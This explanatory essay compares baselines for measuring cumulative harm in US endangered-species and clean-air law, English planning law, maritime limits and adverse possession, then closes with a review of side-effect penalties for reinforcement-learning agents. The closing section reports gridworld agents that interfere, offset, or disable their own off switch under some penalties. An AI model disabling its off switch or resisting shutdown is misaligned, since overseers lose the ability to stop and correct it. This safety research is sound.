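Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. An agency must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for salmon and most sea life, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). The service then writes a "biological opinion", in which it assesses the effects of the action together with an "environmental baseline", the effects of what people have already done in the area. The Act sets no reference date. The baseline is the state of the species at the time of the consultation, so it drifts by design, and protection against accumulated harm depends on how the service uses it.

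The Ninth Circuit's *Nat'l Wildlife Federation v. State of Idaho* (2008), usually cited as *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (NMFS), concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. In 2000 NMFS had found that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight listed kinds of salmon and steelhead, but thought hatcheries and habitat work elsewhere would offset the harm. A court rejected that opinion because some of the promised work was too uncertain.

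NMFS changed its method in a new opinion in 2004. It included in the baseline the dams, the past and present harm from running them, and any operations it thought the agencies had no discretion to change, such as those for irrigation and flood control. It then compared the proposed operation with a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the existing dams that would be best for the fish. NMFS would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if the proposed operation was appreciably worse. It found no jeopardy by this method, although it pointed to no improvement in the condition of the fish or in the dams' effects on them.

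Suppose a river has 1,000 spawning salmon, biologists expect a run of fewer than 400 to die out, and NMFS disregards any loss of up to 5%. Eighteen successive projects that each remove 5% of the remaining fish will all pass, leaving 397. The Ninth Circuit objected that a species could disappear this way, in a "slow slide into oblivion" that the Act exists to prevent. It required NMFS to add the effects of the action to the already damaged state of the species and decide whether together they amounted to jeopardy. In the example, the eighteenth project would then fail, because it takes the run from 418 fish to below 400.

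The first seventeen projects would still pass, because the court did not require agencies to compare the species with a past state. The court also said its reading would not block all federal action once a species was in trouble. An agency jeopardises a species only if its own action makes the species worse off, so it may still take actions that help. In effect, the judgment adds a floor to a drifting baseline, which protects the last 400 fish much better than the first 600.

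The judgment also gave agencies less reason to relabel harm as background. Under the 2004 method, if an operation was moved into the baseline, nobody had to assess its effects unless the rest of the proposal looked appreciably worse than the reference operation. Under the court's method, those effects count towards the total whether or not the operation is in the baseline. The label still matters because an agency only has to change its own action, and later disputes have been about what the baseline should contain.

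The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025), a proposed rule, traces the recent changes. In 2019 the two services defined "environmental baseline" separately as the condition of the species or its habitat in the area without the consequences of the proposed action. The baseline included the effects of ongoing activities and existing facilities that the agency has no discretion to modify. In 2024 the services changed the wording to stress that inclusion depends on the agency's discretion. The 2025 proposal would restore the 2019 wording on that point and add that officials assess the baseline at the time of the proposed action, from the "current condition" of the species. The services describe this as their existing practice, but the change would make the drifting baseline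 explicit in the regulation.

The proposal would also have officials consider whether a consequence would occur even if the action did not go ahead. This is a sensible question about causes, but it lets developers argue that the harm would have happened anyway, as could each of the two neighbours who were ready to plough the meadow.

The proposal would apply only to consultations completed after it took effect. The final rules that the Fish and Wildlife Service announced in July 2026 did not include it. *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms* (Fortozo, 2026) reported that those rules covered protections for threatened species and the exclusion of land from critical habitat. Shortly before, the government had rescinded its definition of "harm" to wildlife, so the term no longer covers changes to habitat. That changes which losses count under another part of the Act, whatever the baseline.

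Congress has considered a larger change. The House Committee on Natural Resources' report *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (2026) recommends a bill that would define the baseline to include existing structures and the "past, present, and future effects" of their physical existence. The dams' existence was already part of the background in the 2008 case. Including future effects matters more, because fish that a dam's presence will kill over the next fifty years would count as background before they died.

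### A cap on new pollution under the US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act comes much closer to what the council needs. National standards set a maximum concentration for each major pollutant, but alone they would let very clean air in a county deteriorate to that limit, one factory at a time. In 1977 Congress therefore created the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme for areas that meet the standards. It caps the total increase in a pollutant above a baseline concentration at an amount called an "increment".

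In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set increments for PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across. The increments are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Class of area | Annual average | 24-hour average |
|---|---|---|
| I: large national parks, wilderness and similar areas | 1 | 2 |
| II: nearly everywhere else | 4 | 9 |
| III: areas a state has chosen for more industrial growth | 8 | 18 |

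Two dates fix the baseline for PM2.5, and both were unchanged in the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The main date in each area is the first day after 20 October 2011 on which a company submits a complete application for a large new or expanded source of PM2.5 there. Pollution already in the air on that day forms the baseline concentration, and later increases from sources of any size use up the increment.

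The other date is 20 October 2010. If construction of a large source began after it, the source's emissions use up increment even if it was running before the area's own baseline date. Without this rule, a company could rush to build a plant before anyone applied for a permit, and the plant's emissions would become part of the background. For sulphur dioxide and larger particles, Congress chose an earlier date, January 1975, more than two years before it passed the law.

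Suppose a company files a Class II county's first application in 2014, when the air contains an annual average of 5.2 micrograms, including 0.2 from a large cement works begun in 2012. The baseline concentration is therefore 5.0, and the cement works has already used 0.2 of the 4.0 available.

| Event | Change | Increment used | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application; cement works already running | None | 0.2 | 5.2 |
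| The first applicant's power station opens | +1.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Small workshops expand | +1.1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| An old mill closes | −0.6 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| A second applicant proposes a paper mill | +2.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The state must refuse the paper mill as designed, although the mill alone would use only half the increment. The applicant can reduce the mill's contribution to 1.8, or someone can free up 0.2 by cutting emissions elsewhere.

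The national standard remains a second limit, and the stricter of the two applies. The annual standard for PM2.5 was 15 micrograms per cubic meter when EPA set the increments. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, then asked a court in November 2025 to set aside the 2024 reduction. Under a standard of 9, a county with a baseline of 7 can add only 2, even though its increment is 4. Congress thus limited both the increase and the total level, and the limit on the total also covers cases where the baseline was already too high.

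Officials usually estimate the increase with a computer model rather than by subtracting an old air sample from a new one. They list what each source emitted on the baseline date and what it emits now, and the model estimates how much the difference has changed the air. This avoids blaming a paper mill for smoke from other causes during a smoky summer, but someone has to maintain the list of sources for decades. Baseline emissions are normally a source's average over the two years before the baseline date, so a factory can't gain much by running at full capacity for a week beforehand.

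The reference date protects the baseline well against large sources but not against the combined growth of many small ones, which becomes part of the baseline if it happens before the first large application. A county that attracts no large factory for twenty years can therefore get steadily dirtier without using any increment.

In 2010, EPA also let small projects skip the combined analysis of all sources. In a Class II area, the exemption covered any proposed source that would add less than 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter to the annual average. Fourteen projects adding 0.29 each could have added 4.06, which is over the limit, without any of them facing a cumulative check. Their emissions would still have used up the increment, so a later, larger applicant would have discovered the overrun, but only after all fourteen had permits. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in *Sierra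 Club v. EPA* (2013), and it no longer appears in the regulation. EPA has since recommended similar thresholds in guidance.

A state that wants more industry can openly enlarge the allowance by moving an area from Class II to Class III, which doubles the annual increment from 4 to 8 without changing the baseline. Under the eCFR, the state must hold a public hearing, publish an analysis of the effects, and get approval from the governor and from local governments representing most of the residents. Tribal governments decide for their own reservations under a separate procedure. No area had made this change by 2010, possibly because the allowance was already large enough or because the procedure was discouraging. Large national parks that existed in 1977 must stay in Class I.

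States can't easily reset the baseline by redrawing the map. A newly designated area may not be smaller than the zone affected by the source that set the baseline date, and its boundaries may not cut across that zone. States can exclude temporary increases from the total, but normally for no more than two years, and they can't renew the exclusion. A council could copy both rules almost word for word, since permanent fences often start as "temporary" ones.

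### Cleared land and England's lookback date

Since February 2024, major developments in England have normally had to leave nature at least 10% better off, through habitat on the site or elsewhere. This requirement is called biodiversity net gain. The developer's ecologist scores the habitat in "biodiversity units", which depend on its type, size, condition and location. Under Schedule 7A of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, added by the Environment Act 2021, the starting value is normally the score on the date of the planning application.

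On its own, that date would reward anyone who cleared a site before applying. Suppose a meadow is worth 20 units and bare ground would be worth 4. A developer who applies with the meadow intact has to deliver 22 units, while one who clears it the week before has to deliver 4.4. If a unit costs £30,000, clearing the meadow first saves £528,000.

Schedule 7A removes this advantage with a second date, 30 January 2020. If someone lowered the habitat's value on or after that date through activities without planning permission or another specified consent, the starting value is the habitat's value immediately before those activities. The developer who bulldozed the site therefore still has to deliver 22 units. Ministers introduced the Environment Bill in Parliament on that date, so an owner who read the bill and then cleared land without such consent could not lower the starting value.

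An undamaged site is measured on the date of the application, whether it has become richer or poorer since 2020. The date of 30 January 2020 only determines which damage the developer has to add back. A meadow cleared in 2019 counts as bare ground, and one that has slowly deteriorated through drought counts at its lower value. The test is whether the habitat is worth less than it would have been without the activities. Much like a counterfactual baseline, it adds back one party's share of the loss but not the background decline.

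The rule is fair to a developer who bought a declining site but, like other counterfactual baselines, it won't protect the total. It can also discourage owners from improving their land. If an owner lets a dull field grow into good habitat before applying, the development must deliver more units than if the owner had kept mowing it.

Developers could still avoid the rule by clearing land under one planning permission and then applying for a different one. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 extended the rule to some clearance carried out from 25 August 2023 under an earlier permission. Under the Act, if nobody can establish what the habitat was worth before the damage, the starting value is also set at the highest that the available evidence reasonably supports. For the strip whose map was lost, where the evidence ranged from 90 to 104 metres, this approach would give 104 metres. Someone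 who destroys habitat therefore gains nothing by also destroying the record, but an innocent later buyer may be held to a starting value that is too high.

In December 2025 the government announced that it would exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares, because surveys can be expensive for somebody building two houses. But exempt sites have no starting value, and their developers have no duty to replace what they remove, so many small losses can accumulate uncounted, and a more careful lookback date would not prevent this.

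### Retreating coasts and preserved maritime limits

In the law of the sea, a "baseline" is the physical line along the coast from which a state measures its maritime zones. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the normal baseline is the low-water line as marked on large-scale charts that the state officially recognises. The state controls the territorial sea up to 12 nautical miles from that line, and has the rights to the fish and seabed resources of an exclusive economic zone up to 200 nautical miles from it.

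Lawyers traditionally held that the baseline moves with the coast, because rights over the sea derive from possession of land. If the land retreats, those rights, including fishing rights, should retreat too. The Convention makes two explicit exceptions. A state can keep certain straight baselines on very unstable coasts, such as deltas, after the shore retreats, and it can permanently fix the outer limit of its continental shelf. Supporters of moving lines infer that the drafters deliberately left other limits unfixed. Their opponents reply that the normal baseline is a line on a chart, and that no article requires a state to update its charts whenever the sea level rises.

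The difference is large for a small island state. A lone island more than 400 nautical miles from its neighbours can support zones covering about 431,000 square kilometres. If it becomes a rock that cannot sustain human habitation or economic life, the Convention gives it only a territorial sea of about 1,550 square kilometres. A sea-level rise that destroys a few hectares of dry land could thus remove more than 99% of that area. If the whole island is submerged, the state has no maritime zones around it under a strictly moving line.

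In August 2021, the members of the Pacific Islands Forum, a group of 18 countries and territories, declared that their maritime zones, once established under the Convention and notified to the UN Secretary-General, would continue "without reduction" regardless of sea-level rise. The members do not intend to revise their published limits as the shore retreats. They argued that they had planned their development in reliance on these zones, and that the Convention was meant to provide stability. They also contributed very little to the warming that threatens them, which makes the loss of their zones harder to justify as a mere fact of geography.

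The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, studied the question for several years. Its study group finished in 2025 and supported preserving the zones. The group gave much weight to legal stability and to the number of states, in and well beyond the Pacific, that had come to support fixed lines or at least not to oppose them. Its conclusion was partly a finding about how states now read the treaty, because the text alone had supported two answers.

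In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded that parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have no obligation to update their charts or lists of coordinates because of sea-level rise, once they have duly established them. The opinion is not binding, but a government challenging a Pacific state's limits would now have to argue against the Court. Boundaries already settled between two states were more secure even before the opinion. In 2014 a tribunal deciding between Bangladesh and India held that the prospect of climate change could not put settled maritime boundaries at risk.

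The words "duly established" mean that a state that drew its baseline too far out to sea cannot protect the error by leaving it on file. A state that never surveyed its coast or deposited its coordinates has a weaker position than one that did, so the ruling gives low-lying countries a reason to complete their records while the reefs are still there. The Court did not settle every question about islands that become uninhabitable.

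Preserving maritime limits disadvantages other countries' fishing fleets, including those of landlocked states, because some of the water would become high seas, open to all of them, if the limits moved with the coast. Ships also still need to know where the shore is, since a captain who relied on a forty-year-old coastline could run aground. Hydrographers can update navigational charts while governments keep the old coordinates for legal purposes, much as the WMO keeps one climate period for present conditions and another for long-term change.

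Losing a coast is also a very large change of circumstances, so one could use Waldron's argument to conclude that the old entitlement should lapse. But the drought on the savanna made other groups need the remaining water, whereas a rising sea does not by itself make distant fishing fleets need the island's tuna more. The people who lost their land may well need the income from the fish more than before.

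### Adverse possession

Land law sometimes accepts an encroachment once enough time has passed, which the preceding rules try to prevent. Under adverse possession, someone who occupies another person's land openly, without permission and as an owner would can eventually become its owner. For unregistered land in England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 normally ends the original owner's title after 12 years of such occupation.

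When a fence creeps, this rule produces a drifting reference point with a delay, because the owner has a separate 12-year period to object to the loss of each new slice of land. If the strip is unregistered and the neighbour takes 0.9 metres every year for 40 years, the slices from the first 28 moves will have been occupied for at least 12 years by the time of the fortieth. The owner has then lost those 25.2 metres, provided that the neighbour's use of them meets the legal test, and can recover only the other 10.8. An owner who sues in the eleventh year can recover everything taken so far.

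Courts and scholars have given several reasons for letting an occupier keep land after enough time has passed. Witnesses die and documents disappear, so a court may reach a worse result by hearing a claim after fifty years than by refusing to hear it. Buyers need to know that a seller has the right to sell a house, without tracing its boundaries back centuries. The threat of losing land also encourages owners to inspect it and to object while a dispute is still small. Some economists add that the occupier is at least using the land, though this is a poor argument where the owner left it unused to protect birds.

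Another reason is that people come to depend on land they occupy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1897 that a thing long used as one's own "takes root in your being", however one came by it. A family that has built a kitchen on two metres of disputed land will suffer more from losing them than a distant owner will gain from getting them back. The argument is strongest when the occupier made an honest mistake. If the occupier knew the land was someone else's, letting them keep it rewards the waiting that a fixed line is supposed to discourage.

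*J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham* shows how harsh the result can be. A development company owned about 23 hectares of farmland and let its neighbours, the Grahams, graze animals there under an agreement that expired at the end of 1983. The company refused to renew the agreement but did not remove the Grahams, who kept farming the land. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company had lost the land, although it was still the registered owner. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights decided by ten votes to seven that the loss did not violate the company's right to property.

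By then Parliament had changed the law for registered land, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission reasoned that if a public register establishes who owns land, buyers can rely on it, and occupation is much less useful as evidence of title. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, an occupier can apply to become the owner after ten years, but the Land Registry first notifies the registered owner. An owner who objects will usually keep the land and has two years to recover it or come to terms with the occupier. Long occupation is therefore no longer enough by itself to transfer ownership, because the owner must also receive a warning and do nothing about it.

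Under the Act's exception for boundary disputes, a neighbour may still acquire adjoining land despite an objection if its exact boundary has not been formally determined and the neighbour reasonably believed, for at least ten years of the occupation, that the land was theirs. In *Brown v Ridley* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that those ten years need not run right up to the application, so a neighbour who discovers the mistake does not have to apply immediately. The exception could help a family who inherited a misplaced fence, but not a neighbour who moves the fence every year, because that neighbour could hardly believe it had always stood on the boundary.

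Many US states do not let private parties acquire government land by occupying it. The usual justification is that the public should not lose its property because an official failed to inspect it. Threatening an owner with the loss of land makes sense when the owner can watch the land and is harmed by neglecting it. An official who neglects the boundary of a public forest loses nothing personally, and many of the people who will be affected by the loss of the trees are too young to object.

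## Choosing a baseline for an AI agent's side effects

The designers of an AI agent often have to decide in advance what will count as damage and express it as a formula, because the agent learns from that formula. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room and says nothing about the vase in its path, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase. Researchers call such damage a side effect, a change in the surroundings that the task didn't require.

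Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on change. A poor choice of reference point can do more harm here than in an inspection, where it leads to a wrong verdict. An agent that learns from a poor reference point may act on it, for example by stopping people from changing things.

Most proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including where the agent is. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and perhaps some reward. Designers usually include an action called "noop", short for "no operation", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

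### The penalty formula

In the method that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2018 and revised in 2019, the agent's total reward at each step is:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β × *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The action leads to state *s*ₜ₊₁, and *d* measures how far that state deviates from the baseline state *s*′ₜ₊₁. The designer sets β, the weight of the penalty for this deviation.

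Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a ban on irreversible changes because some tasks require them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a ban would stop it however much people wanted the omelette. Suppose breaking either a vase or some eggs brings a penalty of 5. The agent does better to walk around the vase if the delay reduces its reward by 1, and to break the eggs if the omelette earns it a reward of 50.

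The fence rule lets the neighbour take up to a metre each year without consequence. The penalty applies to every change that the measure registers, so forty small changes bring forty small penalties. However, neither sets an upper limit on the total, and an agent with a large enough task reward would still do best under the penalty by taking the whole strip.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why a penalty on change might work. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. This is only a rough guide, since some changes are improvements and others don't matter to anyone.

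### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compared three choices of baseline. Each leads to a different measurement for the strip beside the river, which has shrunk from 100 metres to 65 because the neighbour took 20 and the river eroded 15. Suppose the neighbour is the agent and took one of those 20 metres with the latest move.

| Baseline | Symbol | State it describes | Width of the strip | Deviation |
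|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | *s*₀ | The state when the agent began | 100 m | 35 m |
| Inaction | *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The state now if the agent had done nothing since it began | 85 m | 20 m |
| Stepwise inaction | *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The state now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only | 66 m | 1 m |

The number in raised brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. The starting state is a fixed reference point. The inaction baseline is counterfactual, like the dynamic unfished biomass that fisheries modellers calculate. The stepwise inaction baseline is also counterfactual, but it drifts because it includes the results of all the agent's earlier actions.

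"Doing nothing" can have two meanings. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an inaction baseline in 2017, imagined a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent that is present but takes the noop action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because an idle agent may still affect its surroundings. For instance, a robot standing still in a narrow corridor blocks it.

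The baselines also differ in how often the agent is penalized for the same change. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, it incurs a penalty at every step while the deviation lasts, much as a CUSUM total grows at every inspection while a fence stays one metre out of place. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs a penalty only once, when it makes the change. If an agent moves the fence one metre and leaves it there for ten steps, it is penalized for a total of ten metres with the starting-state or inaction baseline, but only one metre with the stepwise baseline. Repeated penalties give the agent a reason to undo the change, which the designer may or may not want.

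### Three measures of deviation

The simplest of the three deviation measures asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It uses a quantity called reachability, *R*(*x*; *y*), which is the expected value of γᴺ when the agent travels from state *x* to state *y* by the best available policy, or rule for choosing actions. *N* is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the measure is "undiscounted" and only the chance of ever arriving matters. The unreachability of the baseline is then:

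*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ)

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues call this flaw magnitude insensitivity.

Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over every state *s* in the set of possible states *S*:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

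The formula calculates how much harder each state is to reach from the present than from the baseline. The "max" excludes states that have become easier to reach.

An appendix to the paper illustrates this with two vases, which have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both are intact, the agent can reach all four states, including the current one. The table uses undiscounted reachability, with both vases intact as the baseline. The last row follows from the same formula.

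| Present state | States the agent can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 | 1 | 2/4 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Relative reachability distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking two. It also prevents the agent from avoiding the penalty by taking small steps, at least in a world where nothing else changes. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase and 1/4 for the second. The total is 3/4, the same as the penalty from comparing the final state directly with the starting state.

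However, each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. Breaking the first adds 1/2, and breaking the tenth adds 1/1,024. The total penalty for breaking a hundred is almost 1, only about twice the penalty for breaking one. The fence had the same problem when the allowance was a percentage of what remained. An average over states measures the share of possibilities that the agent has closed off, and that share grows slowly once most are gone, although the owner may care more about the last vase than about the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. That could correct the problem, but somebody would then have to say which states matter, and a general penalty was supposed to avoid that.

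The third measure is attainable utility, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced. It replaces reachability with success at a set of other goals, ℛ:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|ℛ|) × Σ |*V*ᵣ(*s*′ₜ) − *V*ᵣ(*s*ₜ)|

*V*ᵣ(*s*) is the most reward an agent in state *s* could collect by pursuing goal *r*, with later rewards discounted. These extra goals need not relate to the task. The idea is that an action with a large effect on the world will usually make many goals easier or harder to achieve. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. A designer can count all changes or only losses, whether using relative reachability or attainable utility.

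### The sushi, vase and box worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. They designed or chose each world to expose a particular fault.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. The unwanted behaviour is interference, in which the agent keeps the world close to the baseline by preventing changes it did not cause. With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalised once the customer has eaten, because no action can bring back the uneaten sushi. It can avoid that penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the counterfactual,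 so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should remove the vase and then leave it alone. The unwanted behaviour is offsetting, in which the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. The inaction baseline can cause this because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so a saved vase counts as a deviation, and the agent may be penalised repeatedly until the vase breaks. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent at most once for removing the vase, at the same step as the reward, and putting the vase back would not undo that penalty.

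The box world tests the measure of deviation more than the baseline. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even after pushing the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore the same for both routes, so an agent penalized for it takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

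### Results in the gridworlds

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state in a table and updates it with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and in the last 1,000 the agent always took the action it rated best. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

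Each world also had a performance score, which measured what the designer really wanted and was never shown to the agent. The score was rescaled so that 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes.

| World and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
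|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Avoids interference, but only because the penalty is always at its maximum | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Sushi: relative reachability | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Sushi: attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase: unreachability | Performs well | 0 if discounted; performs well if not | Performs well |
| Vase: relative reachability | Performs well | Offsets, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | Performs well |
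| Vase: attainable utility | Performs well | Offsets when counting all changes; mixed results when counting only losses | Performs well |
| Box: unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box: relative reachability | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Box: attainable utility | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. The sushi and vase worlds therefore mainly show how a penalty can make an agent behave worse, and only the box world shows a penalty preventing damage that the agent would otherwise do.

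The starting-state baseline works in the vase world partly because the designer wants the agent to interfere there, since its task is to prevent the vase from breaking. Preventing the sushi from disappearing is an intrusion, but the baseline cannot distinguish the two cases because in both something irreversible happens unless the agent steps in.

The exceptions in the vase world arise because the agent can still reach every state with a broken vase after the vase is off the belt, though it needs a few more steps than it would from the baseline. A discounted measure counts those extra steps as a small loss. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses gives no penalty, so the agent has no reason to break the vase. If the measure also counts gains, the saved vase is a deviation because it keeps more states within reach.

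Krakovna and colleagues chose β from eight weights using the hidden performance score, which a designer would not have in practice. A score near 1 therefore shows that at least one of the weights worked, but not that a designer could have found it without the hidden score. The zeros are stronger evidence, because none of the eight weights avoided the fault. In the sushi and vase worlds, this is probably because the unwanted behaviour does not reduce the agent's reward, so even a tiny penalty is enough to cause it.

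The researchers also tested a world in which the agent could disable its own off switch to avoid being stopped before it reached the goal. With the starting-state baseline, the agent did not disable the switch under any version of the penalty. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under relative reachability and attainable utility when these penalties counted only losses, but not when they counted all changes. This is presumably because an agent that stays on can do more than one that has been switched off, and a penalty on losses ignores that gain. But counting gains also penalizes useful improvements. The researchers had no results for the stepwise baseline in this world because their method of calculating it assumed that actions always have predictable effects.

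The stepwise baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility passed the sushi, vase and box tests. The inaction baseline also passed all three with undiscounted relative reachability, as long as the measure counted only losses. These were early results in tiny worlds, and the program had a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. It also calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

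*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which describes another reinforcement-learning method, still uses the stepwise baseline because this baseline penalizes the agent only once for a single action and not at all for doing nothing.

### Useful offsetting and unsafe inaction

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so it should offset its action by closing the door. They suggest that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it reverses the purpose of the task, such as by breaking a vase the agent was asked to save. No baseline they reviewed distinguishes between the two kinds of offsetting. The inaction baseline encourages both,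 and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for either.

One proposed solution is to use the inaction baseline and reward the agent at every step in which the task remains complete, for example while the vase is intact. The agent would then lose future reward if it broke the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a large continuing reward could lead the agent to ignore other damage. The continuing reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

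Offsetting a change becomes riskier as time passes. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, observes that people may have made decisions that depend on a change the agent caused long ago, so reversing it could do serious harm. Courts recognise a similar problem when a family has built a kitchen on land that turns out to belong to a neighbour. The review suggests that periodically resetting the inaction baseline might be a reasonable compromise, since an agent would still close a door after walking through it but would have no reason to undo old changes. This baseline also drifts, and the interval between resets determines which changes still count against the agent.

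Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues note that measuring inaction from the start doesn't always avoid this, because a human driver may hand over control when the car is already moving. A designer could replace noop with a safer default, such as staying in lane and slowing down, but would have to work out that default for each kind of task.

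*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes between research on side effects, which uses the no-action baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, and other work that uses something similar to judge how well an agent has performed. A parked ambulance has no impact relative to the no-action baseline, but that is not good performance if a patient is waiting. The paper also describes a different standard that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, the result to expect from an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

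In a chaotic world, the difference between acting and not acting can become very large in ways nobody cares about. A robot that walks across a field may slightly alter next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that penalizing all such differences leaves the designer with two bad options. If the penalty's weight, β, is high, the agent does nothing. If it is low, the agent can cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, since it foresees more differences. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world only in terms of broad features, but the weather is a broad feature that small disturbances can change.

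### SafeLife and larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and warned that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread into complicated patterns. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in a typical gridworld. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, noting that earlier work had mostly stayed in simple gridworlds where a program could often tabulate every state.

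*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the main test of attainable utility at this scale. The agents earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones, but none for leaving the green cells alone. The researchers counted disturbance of the green cells as the side effect.

This experiment uses all three kinds of baseline. For the attainable utility penalty, Turner and colleagues used a stepwise baseline, comparing each action with doing nothing for one step. A simpler "naive" penalty counted the cells that differed from the starting state. To score the finished agents, the researchers used an inaction baseline, comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. An inaction baseline is sensible for scoring here because the agent never learned from the score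 and so had no reason to offset.

Calculating attainable utility for many goals would have been far too slow, so Turner and colleagues used just one. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number, which they used as the extra goal. The table compares the same learning method with and without the penalty. "Spawners" are objects that keep producing new yellow cells at random.

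| Task | Side effects with attainable utility | Reward with attainable utility | Naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% of those without a penalty | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove red cells | About three-quarters | About the same | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
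| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

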